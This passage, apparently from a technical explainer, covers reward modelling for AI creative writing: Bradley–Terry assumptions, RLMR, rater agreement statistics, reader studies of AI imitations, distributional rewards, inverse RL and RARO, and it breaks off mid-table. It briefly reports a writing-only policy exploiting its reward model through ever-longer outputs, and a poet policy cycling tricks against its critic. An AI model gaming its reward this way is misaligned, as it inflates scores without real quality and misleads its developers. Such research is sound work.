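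An individual's preferences can also depend on the alternatives in front of them, as Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) note from a large experimental literature in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) describes the *compromise effect*, in which shoppers who prefer a cheap product to a better one switch to the better one after seeing a third, even more extreme option. A mildly experimental story might seem a more sensible choice beside a wildly experimental one, though this is only an analogy from research on consumers. Showing judges two stories at a time reduces the risk. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds that the problem is not pronounced when a reward model is fitted to pairs in the usual way, but warns that seemingly harmless changes to how developers ask for preferences can make standard training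 fail.

**Transitive choices.** If people prefer A to B and B to C, the model requires them to prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that people break this rule when different qualities decide different comparisons. Imagine a judge who picks whichever story is better on at least two of originality, prose and plot:

| Story | Originality | Prose | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
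| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge may consistently prefer story A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three stories the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though the judge chooses the same way every time. It is hard to say how common such cycles are in creative work, because the two large datasets above can't reveal them. Each MusicRL user compared only two clips for a prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Readers of *The New Yorker* rated captions individually, and ranking captions by their average ratings can't produce a cycle.

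*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that the random variation in score differences has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with the same spread for every pair. Under this assumption, occasional mistakes by judges do little harm. If 90% of careful judges prefer a story but a fifth of all judges choose at random, its share of the votes falls to 82%. The story still has the higher score, though its lead shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5.

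A bias that judges share doesn't average out. Suppose two stories are equally good, but a fifth of the judges are in a hurry and always choose the longer one, while the rest split evenly. The longer story gets 60% of the votes and a reward 0.41 higher, and collecting more votes would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Lambert describes a *prefix bias*, in which the opening of a text has a disproportionate influence on the choice. The data doesn't show when this has happened, because a label records which text won but not which quality decided it, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

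The caption study suggests that reducing random noise in the ratings is not enough. A typical caption had about 114 ratings, so chance had little effect on most averages, but preference training helped only a little. The models' limited ability to write jokes, or the use of GPT-4 as a judge, could also explain the result.

### RLMR

RLMR, a system from Tencent's Hunyuan team, combines a Bradley–Terry reward with checks on the parts of a writing task that have a right answer. Liao, Zhang and colleagues released the paper, *RLMR*, in August 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with "X" and have at most 15 words. A reward model that judges only the writing might give 8.9 to a slogan that follows these rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them, and training would then favour the wrong one.

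The writing reward model learned from 200,000 samples, each containing a prompt, two responses and a record of which response people preferred. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, turns the prompt's requirements into a checklist and passes a response only if it meets all of them. During training, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the system subtracts a penalty from the reward of each response that failed the check. GRPO then compares the adjusted rewards with the group's average.

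The penalty is just large enough to put every failing response below that average:

penalty = (n × highest failing reward + n × margin − sum of all rewards) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that failed, and the margin is how far below the average the highest-scoring failing response must end up. In one of the paper's examples, three responses have rewards totalling 19. The only failing response scored 8, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which cuts the failing response's reward to 4. The group's average falls from 6.3 to 5, so the failing response goes from above average to 1 point below it, and training makes it less likely.

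The adjustment also helps the responses that followed the rules, whatever their quality. If the other two had scored 6 and 5, both would have been below average before the penalty. After the penalty, the 6 is above average, so training makes that response more likely. Training can therefore favor a dull poem of the right length because a brilliant one in the same group was a line too long. Liao and colleagues accept this trade-off because they regard partly meeting a prompt's constraints as failing.

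The system also discards groups from which it could learn little, such as those where every response failed or every reward was very high. The researchers compared it with training on either signal alone and with *linear weighting*, which simply averages the two. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
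| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Linear weighting | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

The first two columns measure writing quality, and the last two measure how well the model follows instructions. IFEval uses requirements that a program can check, such as word counts. WriteEval is the team's own collection of 890 Chinese writing tasks. Its percentages show how often Claude 4 Opus preferred the model's response to a reference response, which human experts had chosen from those of six leading models. The percentages are low partly because the reference responses were strong.

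Training on the writing reward alone improved the writing scores but made the model worse at following instructions. That model reached the highest reward of any version, but its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, so at least part of the rising reward came from exploiting the reward model. RLMR avoided this and beat linear weighting in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models. The exception was ComplexBench with a small DeepSeek model.

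The human results are less clear. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by experts. In the detailed results for 200 WriteEval prompts, judges preferred RLMR to writing-only training 45.5% of the time and to linear weighting 33.5% of the time. Liao and colleagues don't explain how these figures relate to the 72.75%. Because ties are counted separately, RLMR can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still win more often than it loses, so the results are compatible with a real improvement, but 72.75% is not a safe estimate of its size.

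The tests also provide little evidence about creativity. WriteEval's tasks include contracts, official documents and project plans, and only 95 of the 890 are fiction, stories, poetry or lyrics. One of the two detailed case studies is a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, where RLMR did best partly because it included two compulsory sentences word for word. The human judges scored instruction following, content quality and overall usefulness, and their scoring guide mentions originality only in its description of the highest mark for content. The researchers did not measure novelty or diversity, so RLMR could have learned to write similar, competent stories for every user without lowering its scores.

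## Why people disagree about what is creative

A reward model that gives each story a single score can only learn preferences that its judges share, so developers need to know how much judges agree. The agreement rates reported so far are hard to compare, because two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time when picking the best of four continuations, as in Ziegler's study, but 50% of the time when choosing between two clips, as in MusicRL.

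### Measuring agreement

Researchers correct for this with *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. If every option was equally popular, the 38% agreement among Ziegler's labellers gives a kappa of (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.17, and the 60% agreement on music gives 0.20. Agreement was therefore about equally weak in both cases. The 62% agreement among the researchers on Ziegler's team gives 0.49. With more than two judges, *Fleiss' kappa* uses the average agreement over all pairs of judges.

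Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most items. Suppose two judges each call 90% of poems uncreative. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of the poems (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. When one judge calls a poem creative, the other agrees only a quarter of the time.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works. Suppose one judge gives four poems 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the judges rank the poems identically and space them equally. The version of the ICC that also requires the scores to match is 0.77, because the second judge scores every poem one point lower.

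Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, used the ICC to measure agreement between two annotators who rated 200 short texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. The annotators answered twelve questions about each text on five-point scales, three each on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. These four categories come from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of psychological tests. The annotators had calibrated their scores on sample texts in meetings beforehand.

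For GPT-3.5's texts, the ICC was between 0.69 and 0.78 on all four qualities. For the human texts, it was 0.67 for originality and 0.69 for elaboration, but only 0.42 for fluency and 0.45 for flexibility. Tourajmehr and colleagues call the agreement strong throughout, which seems generous for the last two. But a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that the judges gave very different scores. If nearly all the texts are fluent, they differ so little that even small differences between the judges make up much of the variation in scores.

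### What averaging does

Even when individual judges agree weakly, the average of several can be dependable. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k judges:

reliability of k judges = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one judge. If ρ is 0.3, then 30% of the variation in one judge's ratings comes from differences between works that judges in general would recognise, and 70% comes from that judge's own deviations. Averaging ten judges' ratings partly cancels their deviations, reducing the variation they contribute from 70 to 7. The shared variation stays at 30, so the average has a reliability of 30/37, or 0.81.

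| Reliability of one judge | 3 judges | 10 judges | 30 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A reliability of 0.81 means that the average ratings from two panels of ten judges, drawn from the same population, should correlate at about 0.81. The average may still not suit a particular reader. With ρ at 0.3, even the average of a million judges would account for only 30% of the variance in one reader's ratings. The formula also assumes that the judges' deviations are independent, so a bias they share counts as part of the consensus.

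### The Consensual Assessment Technique

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, under which a work is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Researchers set an open-ended task that needs little special skill, such as making a collage or writing a short poem, and ask people who know the field to rate the results.

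Under Amabile's conditions, the judges work alone, use their own idea of creativity and receive no training from the researcher, so discussion or instruction can't explain any agreement between them. They compare the works with one another rather than with masterpieces. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't count against the same works every time. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, which lets the researcher check whether they distinguish creativity from those qualities.

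Studies that use Amabile's technique commonly report reliabilities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for whole panels of judges. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 for ten judges implies only about 0.29 for one. So a panel can be dependable even though two individual experts often disagree.

Genevieve Cseh and Karl Jeffries criticised the consensual assessment technique in *A Scattered CAT* (2019), partly because studies differ in whom they accept as an expert, how many judges they use and how they report agreement. Defining creativity by consensus is also a problem, because agreement between judges shows that they are responding to something in common, but not that it is creativity. Ten teachers might agree closely about a set of poems because they all mark down bad spelling. A poem that half the experts find brilliant and half find worthless also can't score highly, whatever its merits.

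### Writers and ordinary readers judge the same passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether panels with different training agree. They released the study in October 2025 and added many more readers in a March 2026 revision. The experts were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Ernest Hemingway. For each author, they received 20 extracts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, whose content they had to retell.

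GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with a passage by one of these models. Then they bought the books of 30 living authors, divided them into short extracts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each extract. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to write the extracts from their descriptions, leaving the passage used in the test out of the training data.

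Three of the writers and 19 or 21 college-educated readers with no special literary training judged each pair. No writer judged their own work, and nobody was told which passage came from an AI model. In one task, the judges chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

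| AI passages by | Quality: experts | Quality: other readers | Style: experts | Style: other readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the experts preferred the human passages for both style and quality. The ordinary readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI passages for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, but the ordinary readers did so by a wider margin. This difference between the groups became statistically clear only in the revised version, which had 516 ordinary readers instead of the 120 the researchers had planned for.

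The Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reported that the quality result rose from 19.3% to 57.8% among the experts and from 62.1% to 69.9% among the others. These figures match the paper, but they describe GPT-4o alone. The experts chose Claude's passages 43.3% of the time without fine-tuning, with a margin of error from 33% to 54%, which includes an even split. The comparison before and after fine-tuning is also imperfect because the first stage covered 50 authors and the second only 30, and because the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages.

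The human writers may not always have produced their best work. Chakrabarty and colleagues set them no time limit and paid $75 a passage, but according to Revista Bula, one writer said in a later interview that she had worked under time constraints and treated the job as a paid task. Another pointed out having judged extracts rather than a novel.

The study also asked for judgements of quality, not creativity. The instructions mentioned coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the writers and models had to retell events that someone else had invented. The results are therefore more about how well a passage is written than how original it is.

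The experts agreed with each other much more than the other readers did. On quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for those produced after fine-tuning, while the other readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. On style, the experts' kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.54 after fine-tuning, and the other readers' rose from 0.10 to 0.26.

Averaging across judges makes up for much of this difference. For choices between two options, kappa is roughly the reliability of a single judge. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore puts the reliability of the averaged judgements of the prompted passages at about 0.68 for three experts and 0.62 for nineteen ordinary readers. Although the two panels were about equally reliable, one preferred the human passages and the other the AI passages. Adding more ordinary readers would have given a more precise estimate of ordinary readers' preferences, but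 would not have brought that estimate closer to the experts' verdict.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some judges are careless or misunderstand the task. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the short explanation required for each choice. They also flagged explanations that were generic, off topic or inconsistent with the choice. These checks can't catch everyone, but the numbers rule out carelessness as the main reason the two groups differed.

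Random choices alone can't explain why the ordinary readers' preferences differed from the experts', because they can move a group's preference towards 50% but not past it. If the ordinary readers had shared the experts' preferences but many had chosen at random, two readers would have agreed beyond chance only when both were paying attention, so kappa would have fallen with the square of the attentive share. A fall from 0.41 to 0.08 would mean that only about 44% of the readers were attentive. The group would then have chosen GPT-4o's prompted passages about 36% of the time, but it chose them 62% of the time.

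Judges may also apply different criteria. One reader may choose the poem she enjoys more, while another chooses the one that seems more original, even if he doesn't much like it. Amabile's judges rate aesthetic appeal separately from creativity for this reason. Soma Chaudhuri and colleagues examined how aesthetic and creativity judgements of poetry differ in *Evaluating Poetry* (2025).

In the imitation study, readers' preferences sometimes differed widely between style and quality. They chose the fine-tuned imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro 94% of the time for style but only 49% of the time for quality. For Tony Tulathimutte, they chose it 18% of the time for style and 55% for quality. Each figure comes from 72 judgements, only nine of them by experts. If the researchers had asked only which passage was better, some readers might have judged style and others quality.

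Creativity leaves even more room for disagreement. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored 17 language models on quality, novelty and diversity over eight tasks. Models that did well on novelty often did no better than others, or even worse, on the other measures. The study scored models automatically and didn't ask people to judge poems, but its results suggest why it matters which quality a judge has in mind. Judges who weigh novelty and quality differently will tend to choose the same work when the two go together, and to disagree when they don't.

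Expertise changes what people notice. In one pair from the imitation study, GPT-4o compared some weeks in a character's life to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three experts independently criticised this comparison, and two criticised a comparison with tarot cards. More generally, the experts tended to reject passages that an AI detector identified as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this tendency. The other readers did not penalise such passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these readers may pay more attention to grammar, clarity and flow, although the study didn't test this directly.

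An expert isn't automatically right about such a passage, because someone who has read a thousand stories may be tired of a metaphor that still works for most people. Wide reading helps more clearly in judging originality, as with the Dickinson pastiche. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues found in 2008 that students' ratings of short poems were a poor substitute for experts' ratings.

People who have the same expertise, apply the same criterion and pay full attention may still disagree because they have different tastes. To separate taste from carelessness, researchers can ask the same people to judge the same works twice. If a reader's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6, but two different readers' ratings correlate at only 0.3, the reader has lasting preferences that other people don't share. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected only one judgement per reader for each pair and question,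 so they couldn't tell how much of the ordinary readers' disagreement was lasting taste. The groups of readers in *The Reader is the Metric*, described earlier, are some evidence that such tastes exist.

Surveying more people doesn't remove differences in taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. With so many readers, the sampling error is only about a third of a percentage point, but that precision is no reason to think the other 46% misjudged the passages.

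### Ways of asking

How much judges disagree depends partly on whether they rate stories or compare them. With ratings, a judge can score one story at a time and show how much better one is than another. But one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a judge may become harsher as the day goes on. Comparisons avoid both problems, because a judge's harshness need not affect which story they prefer. They record less information, however, because a judge who prefers A to B may think both are superb or both are dreadful.

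Asking judges for a short written reason captures some of what their choice alone leaves out. In the imitation study, the reasons let researchers spot people who weren't taking the task seriously and find the phrases that had annoyed the experts. But writing them takes time. The experts earned $75 for ten judgements of quality and $100 for ten judgements of style, which required reading a third passage. The 720 expert judgements of quality therefore cost $5,400. Hou and colleagues consider this expense and the long wait for results a major obstacle to using human judges when new models appear almost every week.

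A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and a different group of colleagues adapted the Torrance tests to short stories, using fourteen yes-or-no questions. Experts' kappa on individual questions was 0.41, the same as the writers later reached when choosing the better of two prompted passages. The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69. Adding up questions, like adding up judges, cancels out some of the disagreements. Breaking creativity into parts evidently didn't make the parts easy to judge, though the two kappas don't prove that a rubric is useless, because the stories and tasks were different.

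Raters agree more when the questions are about things they can count. One of Tourajmehr and colleagues' originality questions was whether the text contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. Two people who know the terms should usually give similar answers, but a text can contain a simile and still be a cliché. In March 2026, *The Atlantic* described raters who had to follow rules based on counting, such as a limit on exclamation marks. If the limit is three, almost everyone will agree that a story with four has broken it, and kappa will be close to 1. But this is agreement about punctuation, so a developer who trained on these verdicts would have a very consistent reward and might know little more about which stories were good.

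Professional writers can also edit a model's story instead of scoring it. The original and edited versions form a comparison, and the changes show where the writer saw problems. Editing is useful for removing clichés and unnecessary explanation, but less useful when the whole idea is at fault. An editor who would never have written about a lonely lighthouse keeper can only improve the story she is given. Two editors may also make different changes that are equally good, which makes agreement hard to measure.

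Training a panel is another way to get more consistent judgements. The judges discuss sample works until they use the scale in similar ways, as Tourajmehr and colleagues' annotators did. This can clear up misunderstandings, such as whether "fluency" means having many ideas or writing natural sentences, but it removes the independence that Amabile wanted. If a confident judge persuades the others that rhyme is old-fashioned, the panel's agreement will rise, and readers of the results can't tell whether the others would have reached that view alone.

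### Averaging disagreement or modelling it

Averaging people's judgements is most justified when they disagree because of independent mistakes. If they are using different criteria, developers need to ask a clearer question instead, and if they differ in expertise, developers need to decide whose judgement they want. Differences in taste are harder to handle, because the average may describe a preference that few individual readers have.

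Researchers who clean their data have to decide which kind of disagreement they are removing. Ismayilzada and colleagues faced this problem with MuCE, the collection of creativity ratings they used to train their Creative Preference Optimization models. They gathered responses to more than 30 creativity tasks from psychologists and public archives. Between two and 75 people rated each response.

The researchers first looked for uninformative raters using *judge response theory*, which assesses how well judges separate more creative responses from less creative ones, much as exam designers assess how well questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. A judge who gives everything a 3 provides no information. A computer program then tried many combinations of raters in each dataset, kept the most reliable ones, and mixed and randomly altered them to search for better ones. It always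 kept at least two raters. The researchers combined the remaining ratings into one score per response, on a scale from 10 to 50.

Removing judges to maximise reliability should exclude people who misunderstood the task, but it could also exclude people with a minority taste. For example, a panel might have five judges, three who like traditional poems and two who like experimental ones. Suppose their ratings correlate at 0.6 within each group and 0 between the groups. The average correlation is then 0.24, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full panel a reliability of 0.61. Without the two judges who like experimental poems, it rises to 0.82. A program that maximises reliability would therefore drop those two, even though they were as consistent with each other as the other three were. There is no evidence that this happened in MuCE, but the remaining ratings couldn't reveal it, because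 they would look like those of an unusually good panel.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then applied a stricter filter to make training pairs. They kept only responses on which all the remaining raters fully agreed, dropped those scoring below 20, and required a gap of 5 points between the better and worse response. This left 42,058 pairs. They considered full agreement good practice in psychology, citing Cseh and Jeffries, but acknowledged that it may hide real disagreement that a model should represent.

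Suppose a filter keeps only responses whose raters all agree, and raters only say whether a response is creative. If 90% of people would say yes, two raters agree 82% of the time and five raters all agree 59% of the time. If 60% would say yes, two raters still agree 52% of the time, but five all agree only 9% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the divisive responses that many people have rated, but keeps about half of those that only two people have rated. A model trained on the remaining responses sees few examples of work that people argue about, and some of those examples wrongly look as if people agree about them.

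A reward model can instead predict a spread of scores for each output. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the result about pooled preferences and the Borda count in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed a model that learns from ordinary comparisons both an output's average score and how much that score varies. For example, a poem that everyone finds middling and one that readers either love or hate might both average 0. Against a weak poem that scores about −1, the middling poem wins 99% of the time and the divisive one 69%. Against a strong poem that scores about 1, the middling poem wins 1% of the time and the divisive one 31%. (These figures assume a standard deviation of 2 for the divisive poem and 0.3 for the others.) A Bradley–Terry model would give both poems the same score because their wins and losses balance, but a model that also predicts variation can use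 the pattern of wins to tell them apart.

A cautious developer might then reward each poem by the score that 90% of readers would exceed, which is −0.4 for the middling poem and −2.6 for the divisive one. A developer who wants poems that some people love could instead use the score that only 10% would exceed. The divisive poem then gets the higher reward, 2.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness and harmlessness, where caution makes more sense because few people want a chatbot that is superb for some users and dangerous for others. There is less reason for caution with creative writing, since many admired books have readers who strongly dislike them.

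A spread still doesn't show which readers would love the poem. A *personal reward model* gives the same poem different scores for different people. Suppose the model rates two poems for strangeness and clarity, giving the first 0.9 and 0.3 and the second 0.2 and 0.9. One reader weights strangeness at 1 and clarity at 0.5, so she scores the poems 1.05 and 0.65. Another reader uses weights of 0.2 and 1, which give scores of 0.48 and 0.94. A shared reward based on their average weights gives 0.77 and 0.80, so it slightly favours the second poem for everyone, although the first reader clearly prefers the first poem.

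Such a model needs some information about each new reader, and few people will make hundreds of comparisons before asking for a poem. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed a method in which a model infers a short numerical description of a user from a few of their choices and uses it to adjust the reward. The model learns what kinds of preference exist from all users together, so it only needs enough information from a new user to place them among those kinds. With so few choices, it may treat a temporary mood as a lasting preference. It may also keep giving readers what they already like, when part of the point of a creative poem is that they might not have known to ask for it.

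To train a personal reward model, developers need a record of who made each choice. Many collections of comparisons keep only the winning and losing texts. When Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered the ratings for MuCE, they asked other researchers for each rater's scores instead of the averages. They used those scores to decide which raters to drop, but someone else could use them to find out what the dropped raters liked.

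## Learning a reward from examples of admired work

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from work that people already admire, such as published poems, so no one has to compare the model's outputs. In a sense, editors already did the judging when they decided what to publish.

Supervised fine-tuning can use the same collection, but it only teaches the model to copy. During training, the model predicts each token of a human poem from the human's own earlier tokens, so it never has to continue a weak line of its own. When it later writes alone, one poor line can lead to another. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy writes whole poems during training and the learned reward scores them. Supervised fine-tuning can still work well, as the fine-tuned imitations of well-known authors showed.

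Unlike in RLHF, nobody has read the policy's poems and found them worse than the human ones. The developers simply assume it.

### Why examples don't settle the reward

Suppose a poet answers a request for a poem about frost with a short, unrhymed poem that compares frost to a receipt. A reward of 1 for that exact poem and 0 for everything else would explain the choice. So would a reward of 1 for every unrhymed poem, a reward of 1 for every poem under ten lines, or a reward of 0 for everything.

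More examples can rule out some of these rewards, but not the last one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show how to resolve it if we assume that the person being imitated values some randomness as well as reward.

This is the *maximum-entropy* approach. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. A policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy gives each poem a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is the poem's reward. Suppose poets answer a prompt with poem A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 reproduce these proportions, because e raised to those powers gives 6, 3 and 1. A reward of 0 for every poem no longer fits, because it predicts that poets write each one a third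 of the time. Adding the same number to all three rewards still doesn't change the predicted proportions, but this is harmless, as it was with Bradley–Terry scores.

A language model that valued randomness for its own sake would write gibberish, so developers use the KL penalty instead. The formula for the best policy under that penalty then gives

r(y) = β log(h(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

where h(y) is the probability that a human writer produces the poem and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. Suppose human poets compare frost to a receipt in 4% of their frost poems and call it a blanket of white in 2%, while the starting model does so in 1% and 30%. Treating each image as a single output, with β at 1 and the constant at 0, the receipt earns a reward of 1.39 and the blanket −2.71. The reward is therefore highest for what people write and the model doesn't.

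Nobody knows h(y), because developers have only a sample of human poems. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proved that an unrestricted reward leads to a policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. With a finite sample, that policy would never do anything absent from the sample. A useful method therefore has to restrict the reward so that it generalises from the examples.

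### A contest between writer and detective

Earlier methods were also slow, because many of them had to train a policy thoroughly each time they revised the reward. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, alternates between small updates to the policy and to a second network called the *discriminator*. The discriminator estimates the probability D(y) that an output came from the policy rather than the expert. Written for whole poems, and leaving out the entropy term, the objective is

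min over policies, max over discriminators: E_policy[log D(y)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(y))]

E means the average over poems from the source named beside it. The discriminator raises the total by assigning a high D to the policy's poems and a low D to the expert's. The policy lowers the total by writing poems that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

With the frost images above, the best discriminator gives the receipt a D of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the blanket 30/(30 + 2), or 0.94. If the policy's reward is −log D, the reward is 1.61 for the receipt and 0.06 for the blanket, so training shifts the policy towards the receipt. Once the policy uses each image as often as people do, D is 0.5 for every image, so the rewards are equal and no longer shift the policy.

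Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated physical control tasks, and it proved difficult to apply to language. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods with ordinary fine-tuning on summarising, translation and school mathematics. With one family of models, they had to start GAIL from a model that had already been fine-tuned, and with another, GAIL was very hard to keep stable. They had more success with IQLearn, which has no discriminator and adds a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss so that training takes later tokens into account.

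IQLearn performed as well as fine-tuning or better, and its outputs overlapped less with one another. Training partly on the model's own outputs increased variety but barely improved performance further. The researchers did not test creative writing, where variety matters more. They measured variety by counting shared strings of words, which can miss that two stories have the same plot.

### Deriving the update

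A developer can look for the reward by asking which one would make the human poems most probable. For any reward, the best policy gives a poem y a log-probability of

log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. Raising a human poem's reward increases the second term. But Z is a sum over all possible poems, so raising the rewards of other poems makes the human one less likely, especially if the policy often writes them. If φ stands for the reward model's parameters, the direction that raises the average log-probability of the human poems fastest is

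(1/β) × (average of ∇r(y) over human poems − average of ∇r(y) over the policy's poems)

where ∇r(y) is the change in φ that most increases the reward of y. In words, the developer raises the reward of the human poems, lowers the reward of the policy's own poems, retrains the policy on the new reward, and repeats.

Suppose people answer a prompt with poem A 70% of the time and poem B 30%, while the starting model writes A only 20% of the time. Both rewards start at 0, β is 1 and the step size is 0.5. A's share is 50 percentage points higher among the human poems than among the model's, so its reward rises by 0.25, and B's falls by the same amount. The retrained policy writes A 29% of the time, and after another round, 38%. The rewards stop changing when the policy writes A 70% of the time, because the two averages then cancel.

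The policy therefore produces the same mixture of poems as humans do, instead of writing A every time. By contrast, training on comparisons with a weak KL penalty can make a policy write the majority's favourite almost every time, as in the earlier example with two stories. But learning from examples only has this advantage if there are enough examples to show the mixture, and most collections contain only one human poem for each prompt.

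### How RARO trains a poet and a critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied these ideas to poetry. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), replaces GAIL's discriminator with a language model, the *critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper was released in November 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

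The researchers first considered a critic that classifies a single poem as written by a human or by the policy. They show that rewarding this critic for correct answers follows from the update above. But as the policy improves, its poems become harder to distinguish from human ones. The critic's answers eventually become guesses, and the policy's rewards become mostly noise. RARO therefore gives the critic a human poem and a policy poem together, and allows a tie as an answer.

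The poems came from a collection of about 40,000 on the Poetry Foundation's website. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a short request that the poem could have answered. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy receives a request, reasons about it and writes a group of 16 poems.
2. The critic compares each of them with the human poem and chooses one or calls a tie. Its instructions describe it as a poetry critic and professor of creative writing.
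3. The verdict determines the policy's reward.
4. The critic judges further pairs and earns its own reward for identifying the human poem. Half of these pairs are new, and half come from a *replay buffer*, a store of all the earlier pairs.
5. GRPO updates the policy and the critic together. They are the same language model with different instructions, so each update changes both.

The replay buffer is there because a critic trained only on recent poems forgets how to detect older tricks. The poet can then use one trick until the critic learns to detect it, switch to another, and later return to the first. The poet and critic share a model partly to save memory and partly because what the model learns in one role may help in the other.

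For a single pair, the rewards in the poetry experiments were:

| Critic's verdict | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The human poem | 0 | 1 |
| A tie | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The policy's poem | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the critic compares the policy's frost poem with a human one, and has a 50% chance of choosing the human poem, a 30% chance of calling a tie and a 20% chance of choosing the policy's. The policy's expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.38. The critic's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.65.

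If a group had four poems instead of 16, and two lost, one tied and one won, their rewards would be 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.4. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.4, −0.4, +0.2 and +0.6, so training makes both the tied poem and the winner more likely. RARO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which avoids the problem described earlier of magnifying tiny gaps.

If a critic estimates a 70% chance that it can identify the human poem, its expected reward is 0.7 for choosing a poem and 0.5 for declaring a tie, so it should choose. The two options have equal expected reward only when its estimate is 50%. A tie gives the policy slightly more than the 0.5 it would average if the critic guessed at random, and it removes the randomness from the reward. Two equally good poems can therefore get the same reward instead of one getting 1 and the other 0.

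### What RARO achieved on poetry

The researchers tested the method on 256 requests held out of training. The table shows how often poems from each version of Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat the human poem, and their average score when rated alone.

| Training method | Wins against human poems | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 54.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 65.4 |
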